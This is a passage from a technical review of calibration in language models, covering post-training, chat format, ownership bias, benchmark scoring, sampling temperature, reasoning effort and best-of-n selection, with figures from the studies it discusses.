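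In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, however, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and responses was enough to worsen the calibration of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on MMLU. The two results are compatible, because minimising cross-entropy on a collection of instructions does not guarantee good calibration on exam questions that differ from them. Huang and colleagues attribute the damage partly to this mismatch. As a remedy, they tested *label smoothing*, in which the training target for each token gives a little probability to all the other tokens. It reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, but helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less than the 8-billion-parameter one.

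The most direct test of the theory by Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They sampled each of five Qwen2.5 base models 50 times per GSM8K question, then trained a small add-on to predict the resulting answers from the question alone. The model was well calibrated when the add-on predicted its answers well, and less so when the add-on predicted them poorly, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model answering in sentences. This correlation supports the theory but doesn't establish the mechanism, and it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one set of questions.

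Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model may distribute its answers very differently when a question is paraphrased. Fifty samples from one prompt therefore measure the model's uncertainty about that prompt, which may differ from its uncertainty about the question. Cox and colleagues found that sampling across several paraphrases gave confidences that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

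### Training or chat format?

Post-trained models usually receive their input in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Earlier comparisons had tested base models without this format and post-trained models with it, so either the training or the format could have caused the difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the two by adding a condition in which post-trained models receive the same plain prompt as base models. The experiment covered a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, with the token probabilities of all four options as confidences, the averages over the six models were:

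| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Training accounts for 0.131 of the total increase in ECE and the chat format for another 0.027. Accuracy rose while calibration worsened, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would miss the decline. The increase in ECE varied greatly between models. It rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

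The good calibration of base models doesn't extend to the confidence they state. When the prompt asked for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. These figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options one at a time, including the wrong ones. Only one option can be correct, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. But when the prompts presented the options as the model's own answers, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the prompt asked for confidence.

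Those totals fell to between 135% and 243% when the user appeared to have supplied the answers. The study calls this effect of apparent authorship *ownership bias*. Moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's raised average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points and ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the prompt asked for confidence. The experiment placed every option in the assistant's message, whether or not the model would have picked it, so the bias isn't simply a result of models recognising answers they had chosen. It also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, it raised confidence on MMLU by 8 to 22 points.

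Developers can use the bias to improve calibration by having a program paste a model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining, and in some cases it made post-trained models as well calibrated as their base versions. But it doesn't change the model, so confidences obtained in any other way stay the same.

Other evidence also indicates that post-training distorts a model's information about its own accuracy without erasing it. Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment could not have worked if the RLHF model's probabilities were no longer related to accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* identified a direction in the internal activations of base models that corresponds to stated confidence. Shifting the post-trained versions' activations along the same direction raised or lowered their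 stated confidence in all three model families tested. *BaseCal* (2026) applies the same idea by using signals from a base model to recover calibrated confidence from the internal activations of its post-trained version.

### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that post-trained models guess confidently because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and a model that always guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring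 guide such a response may still score lower than one that contains errors.

Their proposed solution is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few extra tests for false statements would carry little weight against many that reward guessing.

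The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it only partly explains why their confidences are wrong. A benchmark that ignores confidence would give a model the same score for a guess marked "30% sure" as for one marked "99% sure", so it rewards neither accurate nor exaggerated stated confidence. Scoring affects sampled agreement more directly, because a benchmark that scores only correctness favours a model that always gives its most common answer, as in the 60% example above. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether changing the scoring would improve calibration. They rely on the mathematics of scoring and on the assumption that developers train for the benchmarks they report.

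### Which model should a system be compared with?

Most people use post-trained models, so part of the gap between a well-calibrated base model and a deployed system arises before any scaffold is added. Suppose a developer measures an ECE of 0.25 for a system built on a typical model from the MMLU comparison. The scaffold appears to have quadrupled the error if the developer compares this with the base model's 0.062, but it added only 0.03 to the post-trained model's 0.220 in chat format. The chat format is a very thin scaffold, and a developer who counts it as one would use the post-trained model's ECE without it, 0.193, as the baseline.

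The comparison also has to use the same confidence signal and the same questions. Outsiders can't make the full comparison for most commercial models because the companies release neither the base versions nor calibration results. Most of the evidence on how post-training affects calibration comes from open models, and the size of the effect in the most capable commercial systems is unknown.

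## Does the sampling temperature change calibration?

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated when sampled at temperature 1. Developers often recommend a different temperature. Yang and colleagues used the developers' recommended temperatures in their main experiments, which were 0.6 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.7 for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b.

Temperature enters at the last step before the model picks a token. The network computes a raw score zᵢ, called a *logit*, for each possible token i, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

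pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

This amounts to raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks the top one.

Temperature scaling, the recalibration method described earlier, uses the same formula to change the confidence attached to each answer without changing the answer. The sampling temperature changes what the model writes, so it can also change how often the model is right. A developer can use both at once, with a different T for each.

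### A calibrated model at four temperatures

Suppose a model answers many questions with a single token. At T = 1, it gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B a probability of 30% for each question. The model is calibrated, so A is right on 70% of the questions and B on the rest.

| Sampling temperature | How often the model answers A | How often A is right | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
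|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

At T = 0.5, the odds of 7:3 become 49:9, or 84%. With many samples, the second column is the sampled agreement, and the third is the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Temperature changes the sampled agreement, but the share of questions answered correctly stays at 70%. Sampled agreement is therefore 14 points too high at T = 0.5, 30 points too high near T = 0, and 10 points too low at T = 2.

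Someone who reads only one answer benefits from a low temperature. At T = 1 that answer is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% near T = 0. However, agreement among repeated answers is worst calibrated near T = 0.

The sampling temperature affects the calibration of token probabilities only if the developer records them after applying it. Before the temperature is applied, answer A has a probability of 70% and answer B has 30%, and both figures match how often the answers are right. They remain correct at any sampling temperature, which only changes how often the model gives each answer. If the developer records the probabilities after applying T = 0.5, A has 84% but is still right 70% of the time, and B has 16% but is still right 30% of the time.

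Capability calibration, which compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on each question, responds differently to temperature. At T = 1 the expected accuracy is 70% on questions where A is right and 30% where B is right. Near 0 it is either 100% or 0%. If confidence is the same for both kinds of question, its best value is the average accuracy at each temperature. With that value, the capability Brier score worsens from 0.034 at T = 1 to 0.10 at T = 0.5 and 0.21 near 0. The response Brier score, which compares confidence with single answers, meanwhile improves from 0.244 to 0.231 and then 0.21. The two scores meet near 0 because repeated answers to the same question no longer vary.

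Many systems also use *top-p* sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The recommended p for Qwen3-8B is 0.8, so a one-token answer with a probability of at least 80% after the temperature adjustment is always chosen. This further increases agreement between samples.

### Longer answers

These figures are exact only for one-token answers, because the formula applies to each token and not to the meaning of the whole answer. With longer answers, lowering the temperature can favour the most common wording even when a different meaning is more likely overall. Suppose the right answer can begin with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 20%, and the wrong answer begins with a single token at 40%. The model gives the right answer 60% of the time at T = 1 and 43% of the time at T = 0.5, and this share approaches 0% as T approaches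 0.

When a model reasons before answering, one unlikely early token can lead to a different line of argument, and no simple formula connects T to the final answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) accordingly treats the answer distribution as changing with temperature, even with unlimited samples.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, examined the effect of temperature on individual problems. They gave four small Qwen3 models problems in mathematics, programming and social reasoning, and drew 1,024 answers per problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one answer at temperature 0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures, but the sets of hard problems it solved at least once differed between temperatures.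 Their worked example is weak evidence of this difference, since it compares two successes in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 with none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would all fail about 13% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty about each next token from the probabilities *before* the temperature adjustment. This uncertainty still rose with the sampling temperature, because sampling unlikely tokens produced text whose continuation was harder for the model to predict. So for long answers, using the unadjusted probabilities doesn't fully remove the effect of sampling temperature on the measured uncertainty.

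### What happens to accuracy and confidence in practice?

In the 70/30 example, accuracy rises as the temperature falls. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found the same pattern on factual questions for every model and dataset it tested, though accuracy changed less in larger models. More recent tests show hardly any change. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions for four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point.

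Yang and colleagues tested three models on trivia, school mathematics and exam questions at their recommended temperature, half of it and a quarter of it. Average accuracy never changed by more than 1.2 points, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. The rank correlation between a question's expected accuracy at the recommended temperature and at a lower one was 0.92 to 0.97 on trivia and 0.85 to 0.98 on exams. It was 0.64 to 0.87 on mathematics, where the models solved nearly every question and small changes could reorder them. The largest mean squared difference in expected accuracy was 0.021, for gpt-oss-20b on trivia between T = 1.0 and T = 0.25. That corresponds to a typical shift of about 14 points per question, which is considerable when predicting success on a particular question.

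They conclude that capability calibration is stable across temperatures, and most of their Brier scores stay close to the original ones. The clearest exception is the stated confidence of gpt-oss-20b on trivia. Its Brier score worsened from 0.120 at T = 1.0 to 0.163 at 0.5 and 0.186 at 0.25, although average accuracy barely changed. As in the 70/30 example, some worsening is expected because expected accuracies move towards 0 and 1 as the temperature falls. After isotonic regression, the score rose only from 0.081 to 0.098, so recalibration removed most of the increase.

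The most detailed temperature sweep is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Their model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to predict news events. It answered 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, stating its confidence each time. Up to about T = 1.6, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of 37% and stated confidence stayed near 50%, while agreement among the sampled answers fell from 66% to 30%. The ECE of the stated confidence was between 0.110 and 0.150 throughout.

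Stated confidence was thus too high at every temperature, while sampled agreement fell from far above the accuracy to below it as temperature rose. Accuracy likely held steady in part because, for many questions, the right answer was not among the model's candidates. Scattering the samples over several wrong answers lowers agreement without lowering accuracy. Sarfati and colleagues found something similar in a larger model of the same family, where the right answer was usually missing from the candidates when the model's immediate answer was wrong.

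*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that average token probability fell as the temperature rose, and that this probability was a better guide to correctness in instruction-tuned models than in a base model.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions and derived confidence from how widely ten sampled answers spread over the four options. Raising the sampling temperature (T) from 0.6 to 1.0 made little difference to calibration or discrimination, except in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model. Its accuracy and calibration both declined, and its ECE of 0.119 at T = 1.0 was the highest of the ten. Testoni and Calixto call the comparison exploratory and don't explain the exception.

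The evidence on temperature is thin, although nearly every system uses this setting. The one detailed sweep covers a single specialised model. The other two calibration studies are appendix checks, one with three temperatures per model and the other with two. None of the three compares a base model with its post-trained version across the same temperatures, or varies the temperature of a leading commercial model. The studies agree that the effect depends on how confidence is obtained, and that confidence based on agreement between sampled answers is the most sensitive to temperature.

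### Choosing a temperature for sampled agreement

Changing the temperature can also improve the calibration of sampled agreement. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied language models that read another model's internal activations and report in words what they find, in this case a secret word. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for one of these models to 2.0 for another, and accuracy alone didn't predict it. Choosing the T at which average agreement equals accuracy on a few labelled examples worked well. Five secret words were enough to bring the ECE on the others close to the best value. Without any labels, T = 1.0 was the safest choice.

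The best temperature for calibration varies by model and task. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tested models that judge other models' answers, calibration error was highest at T = 0 and, for most models, lowest at T = 0.7.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature per model and dataset by maximising the probability of the correct answers' tokens on labelled examples. They sampled ten responses at that temperature and grouped them by meaning. Across three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fitted temperature generally gave better calibration than the fixed values of 0.5 and 1.0 common in earlier research. On questions about a supplied passage, where the models were already well calibrated, it mainly improved discrimination.

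Changing the sampling temperature, unlike recalibrating after the fact, produces new samples, which may separate right answers from wrong ones better. For Qwen-2.5-7B on those passage questions, the spread of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.57 at T = 1.0, 0.67 at T = 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted temperature.

Lamb and colleagues also tried methods with many more parameters, such as a separate temperature for each token position, and these usually did worse. They argue that a single temperature can't overfit to filler words and preserves the ranking of tokens at each step. But this doesn't guarantee that the ranking of meanings is preserved, as the example with three wordings shows, so the method has to be judged by its results. Those results cover short factual answers, and the scoring was lenient because an answer counted as right if any of up to four responses from the largest group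 matched the reference.

### Models that barely vary their answers

Temperature can only adjust a spread of probabilities that is already there. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls at T = 1.0, it chose A every time.

The logits explain why temperature doesn't help. For two options, the softmax formula gives

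z_A − z_B = T × ln(p_A/p_B).

A 70/30 split between two options requires a gap of 0.85 × T between their logits, where T is the sampling temperature. On some targets, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 14 between the top two logits. A 70/30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but the API allows at most 2. With a gap of 14, the second option appears about once in 1.2 million calls at T = 1 and once in 1,100 at T = 2.

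They traced the problem through the training of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage. The measure is *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's answers into the requested distribution. It averages over five targets, including a fair coin and a 70/30 split:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
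| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers | 0.442 |

The base model was a poor sampler, and every training stage made it worse. Additional training alone isn't enough to cause this. One version of Qwen2.5 was trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning. It scored 0.168, close to its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

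Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same contrast when they asked for a random digit. Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. No temperature up to 10 produced the requested distributions, and the highest temperatures produced more malformed answers. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), no model gave more than 30% valid answers at a temperature of 3. Fine-tuning the models on target distributions worked better than any temperature.

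These experiments test whether a model can follow a given distribution, not whether it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. But they cast doubt on agreement between samples as a measure of confidence in post-trained models. A model may give the same answer ten times because it tends to repeat its top answer, even when it has information that favours an alternative 30% of the time. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found a similar concentration on single tokens in scientific question answering. It argues that once the gaps between logits are this large, their differences are mostly noise, so rescaling them can't restore calibration.

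Asking for the probabilities directly may recover some of the lost information. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out the distribution instead of sampling from it, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. That test was easy because the prompt included the target. A harder test used 100 opinion-survey questions without giving the results in the prompt. With a single request for the distribution of public responses, the model came within 0.22 of the real survey, compared with 0.46 when it answered once for each of 100 simulated respondents.

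## Does longer reasoning help or harm calibration?

Many deployed models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length, and providers often let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for by setting a token limit (the *reasoning budget*) or an effort level such as "low" or "high". Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how longer reasoning affects calibration. One found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without long reasoning, while the other concluded that larger budgets make models overconfident.

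Longer reasoning could help or harm calibration, because it changes accuracy as well as confidence. If a model goes from 60% confidence and 50% accuracy to 90% confidence and 85% accuracy, its overconfidence falls from 10 percentage points to 5. If accuracy rises only to 60% with the same rise in confidence, its overconfidence grows to 30 points.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) contained short factual questions, and the other four came from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice exams. They prompted every model to work out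 an answer, assess it, and choose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better than its counterpart on every calibration measure.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen was right 72.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.042, while its counterpart Qwen2.5-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.129. More than 80% of Qwen2.5-Instruct's answers fell in two confidence ranges, centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence varied more, though it rarely went below 55%.

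Qwen3-32B should offer the cleanest comparison because the same network can answer with or without reasoning. However, its published results with reasoning are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on all six question sets. One set of results was probably copied by mistake, which leaves about 30 usable comparisons.

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off chains of thought at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and made the models answer at each point. On the two factual sets, the reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily while their accuracy changed little. The other models' calibration showed no consistent trend, and for some it worsened.

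They also had GPT-4.1 remove parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before the model stated its confidence:

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
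| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Considering other answers improved calibration most, while explicitly reasoning about confidence made little difference. When the chain of thought only supported the final answer, expected calibration error (ECE) was about as high as with no chain of thought. Without the hedges, the model became overconfident, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well.

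Models without special training for long reasoning can get some of the same benefit. Yoon and colleagues showed three such models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked them to reason similarly. All three became better calibrated on both factual sets, while accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029.

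### Evidence that longer reasoning harms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) marks many statements in its reports with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high confidence". In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed these labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models without search, with 48.7% correct. Three people without expertise in climate science averaged 36.2%, and a small classifier trained on other IPCC statements reached 53.7%.

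Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model tested with different reasoning budgets. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues turned the labels into numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model's average was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. They found the same pattern with expert ratings of how strongly the evidence links substances and exposures to cancer. The excess there grew from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned.

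The experiment shows that a few hundred tokens of reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash rate scientific evidence as stronger than experts did. That is a problem for a system that explains science to the public, but it isn't miscalibration as defined here, because these figures don't measure the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could label a climate statement "very high confidence" while being only 30% sure that the experts chose that label.

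Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But the IPCC reports are public and each label appears directly after its statement, so a search may have returned the answer itself. The researchers report no test that ruled this out.

### Does the source of confidence matter?

Agreement among sampled answers can understate a model's accuracy when the model reasons first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 70 of 100 chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 30 reach many different wrong ones. The most common answer is nearly always right on such questions, but agreement is only 70%.

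In their theory, pretraining doesn't correct this because the model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. However, 70% is the right confidence for someone who sees only one chain of thought. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, whose problems are mostly competition-level.

Token probabilities tend to become more extreme after reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to choose among listed options, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the option letters. The "Instant" versions answer immediately. The "AutoThink" versions also start with an immediate answer, but if no option reaches 90%, they reason and then produce a second set of probabilities. The final confidence is then a weighted average, with 25% of the weight on the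 first set and 75% on the second. In one example, a model had to apply a company's rules to a data request. It first gave 57% to "escalate" and 41% to "approve", the correct answer. After 159 tokens of reasoning, it gave 99.5% to "approve", which made the final confidence in that answer 85%.

The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DecisionPivot** | | | |
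| Instant | 7.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| AutoThink | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| **Held-out questions, AutoThink** | | | |
| Read after reasoning | 8.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Read after reasoning, with temperature scaling | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Blended | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

DecisionPivot consists of 7,800 decisions, many of which require calculation, such as finding conflicts in a schedule. AutoThink was better calibrated at the two smaller sizes but not at 27 billion parameters, where it was underconfident on average. The two versions also differ in their training and in how the network processes the prompt, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference in calibration.

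On the other test, which used 2,986 held-out questions similar to the training data, the blend was better calibrated at every size than the probabilities read after reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues chose the blend's weights to minimise the Brier score on held-out data, which gives the blend an advantage. But temperature scaling worked about as well, so reasoning had mostly exaggerated the confidence without destroying the information in it.

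Changes in accuracy help explain why the two tests differ. On the DecisionPivot questions that the largest model reasoned about, accuracy rose from 57% to 93%, which justified much higher confidence. On the held-out questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. Once a chain of thought ends in "approve", the model probably assigns a very high probability to the letter for that option, whether or not the argument was sound.

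Kumaran found other evidence that token probability becomes less useful after reasoning. In models without explicit reasoning, token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. In four reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its chain of thought, so the probability of the final answer leaves out much of it.

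### Frontier models at different effort settings

More effort sometimes helps only up to a point. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 200 multiple-choice questions at three effort settings and asked for its confidence. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The last two scores differ only slightly, and the improvement over low effort may not be entirely due to better calibration.

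Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it with step-by-step reasoning, then showed them the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The ECE before and after was:

| | Trivia | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.483 → 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.341 → 0.472 |

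*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns the model's capability, from confidence afterwards, which concerns one response. A single response should be easier to judge, and it usually was. Sonnet's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.50 before reasoning to 0.79 afterwards, but on the logic puzzles both its calibration and its discrimination got worse.

Kumaran offers a possible explanation. In reasoning models too, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was correct. Arguing for an answer may increase a model's commitment to it even if the argument is wrong. But that doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 improved on the same puzzles.

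For numerical questions, researchers often ask models for a range that should contain the true value with a given probability, such as 95%. *Coverage* is the share of ranges that do contain it. Studies disagree about whether more reasoning effort improves coverage. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts made with background information and found that more effort generally improved coverage, though GPT-5.1 gained little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant change in coverage across models, though their ranges narrowed. On health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40.3%, so the narrower ranges often surrounded the wrong number.

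The largest benefit from longer reasoning appears in *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026). AI agents had to design heating experiments, measure a material's thermal properties with the help of a supplied simulator, and give a 95% range for each property. In 38 tasks, the simulator left out relevant physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. At default effort, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2.

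Weston and colleagues score each range by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth, both on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better. Opus improved from 0.77 at default effort to 0.028 at its best setting. It can't have done this just by giving wider ranges, because extra width also raises the score. At default effort its typical estimate was about 17% off, so the higher setting must have made the estimates more accurate. Asking models for wider ranges didn't help.

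The Claude 5.5 models used 13 to 31 times as much reasoning at maximum effort to achieve this improvement, and older and open-weight models did not improve. Fable 5.2 and Astra were already well calibrated at their default settings, so the choice of model mattered as much as reasoning effort.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) attributes GPT-5.2's poor calibration on prediction-market questions to extended reasoning. GPT-5.2's ECE at extra-high effort was 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. But these are different models from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning effort.

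### How much of the conflict remains?

The two 2025 studies mostly don't contradict each other. Yoon and colleagues measured models' confidence in their own answers and mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues measured how models rated scientific evidence and varied the reasoning budget. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of the reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve further.

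The type of task explains some of the other differences. A model can work out a schedule conflict from the question, but it can't reason its way to a birthday it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at low effort, considered a few possible answers to a factual question and declined to choose. With more reasoning, it settled on a wrong answer and became more confident as it recalled or invented supporting details.

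*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar effect on questions that models got wrong at every effort level. Going from low to high effort raised ECE by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so ECE equals average confidence, and the increases mean that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. The result doesn't show whether calibration worsened overall, since higher confidence in correct answers may have been justified.

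Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism they call "hypothesis lock-in", in which the first few sentences of a chain of thought commit the model to an answer, later sentences mostly support it, and confidence rises with every step. Their experiment, on 47 trick questions, doesn't establish this. For the one model they tested at several reasoning budgets, ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.015 as the budget grew. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget, which is impossible with ECEs that low.

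Lock-in also can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration on trivia, where models have little to work out. Their results with edited chains suggest that it matters whether the model considers alternatives or only collects support for its first idea. We don't yet know what determines which of these a model will do on a given question. None of these studies measured stated confidence, token probability and sampled agreement on the same frontier model at several effort settings, so the effect of the reasoning budget can't be fully separated from the effect of the confidence signal.

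## Does calibration survive choosing the best of several answers?

A system can use extra computation to generate several answers instead of reasoning longer about one. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n candidate answers to a question, a *verifier* (another model) scores each for correctness, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Even if the verifier's scores match accuracy on single answers, the winning scores may be far too high to show users as confidence.

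Choosing the best of several answers causes miscalibration in two ways. It favours answers whose verifier scores are too high by chance, and it changes the mix of questions on which a given score appears. Calibrating the verifier on single answers corrects for the chance errors but not for the changed mix.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts often estimate the value of several options, such as investments, and pick the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the winning estimate is too high on average, even if each option's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. This happens because an option is more likely to win when its value is overestimated.

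Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment is smaller if the options differ in value, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. It is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A simulation error had made the original figures for the last two cases, 0.22 and 0.05, much too low.

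The average overestimate grows with the number of judgments compared. When the highest of n judgments of the same item is chosen, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as σ × mₙ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This expected maximum is 0.85 for three draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for 32.

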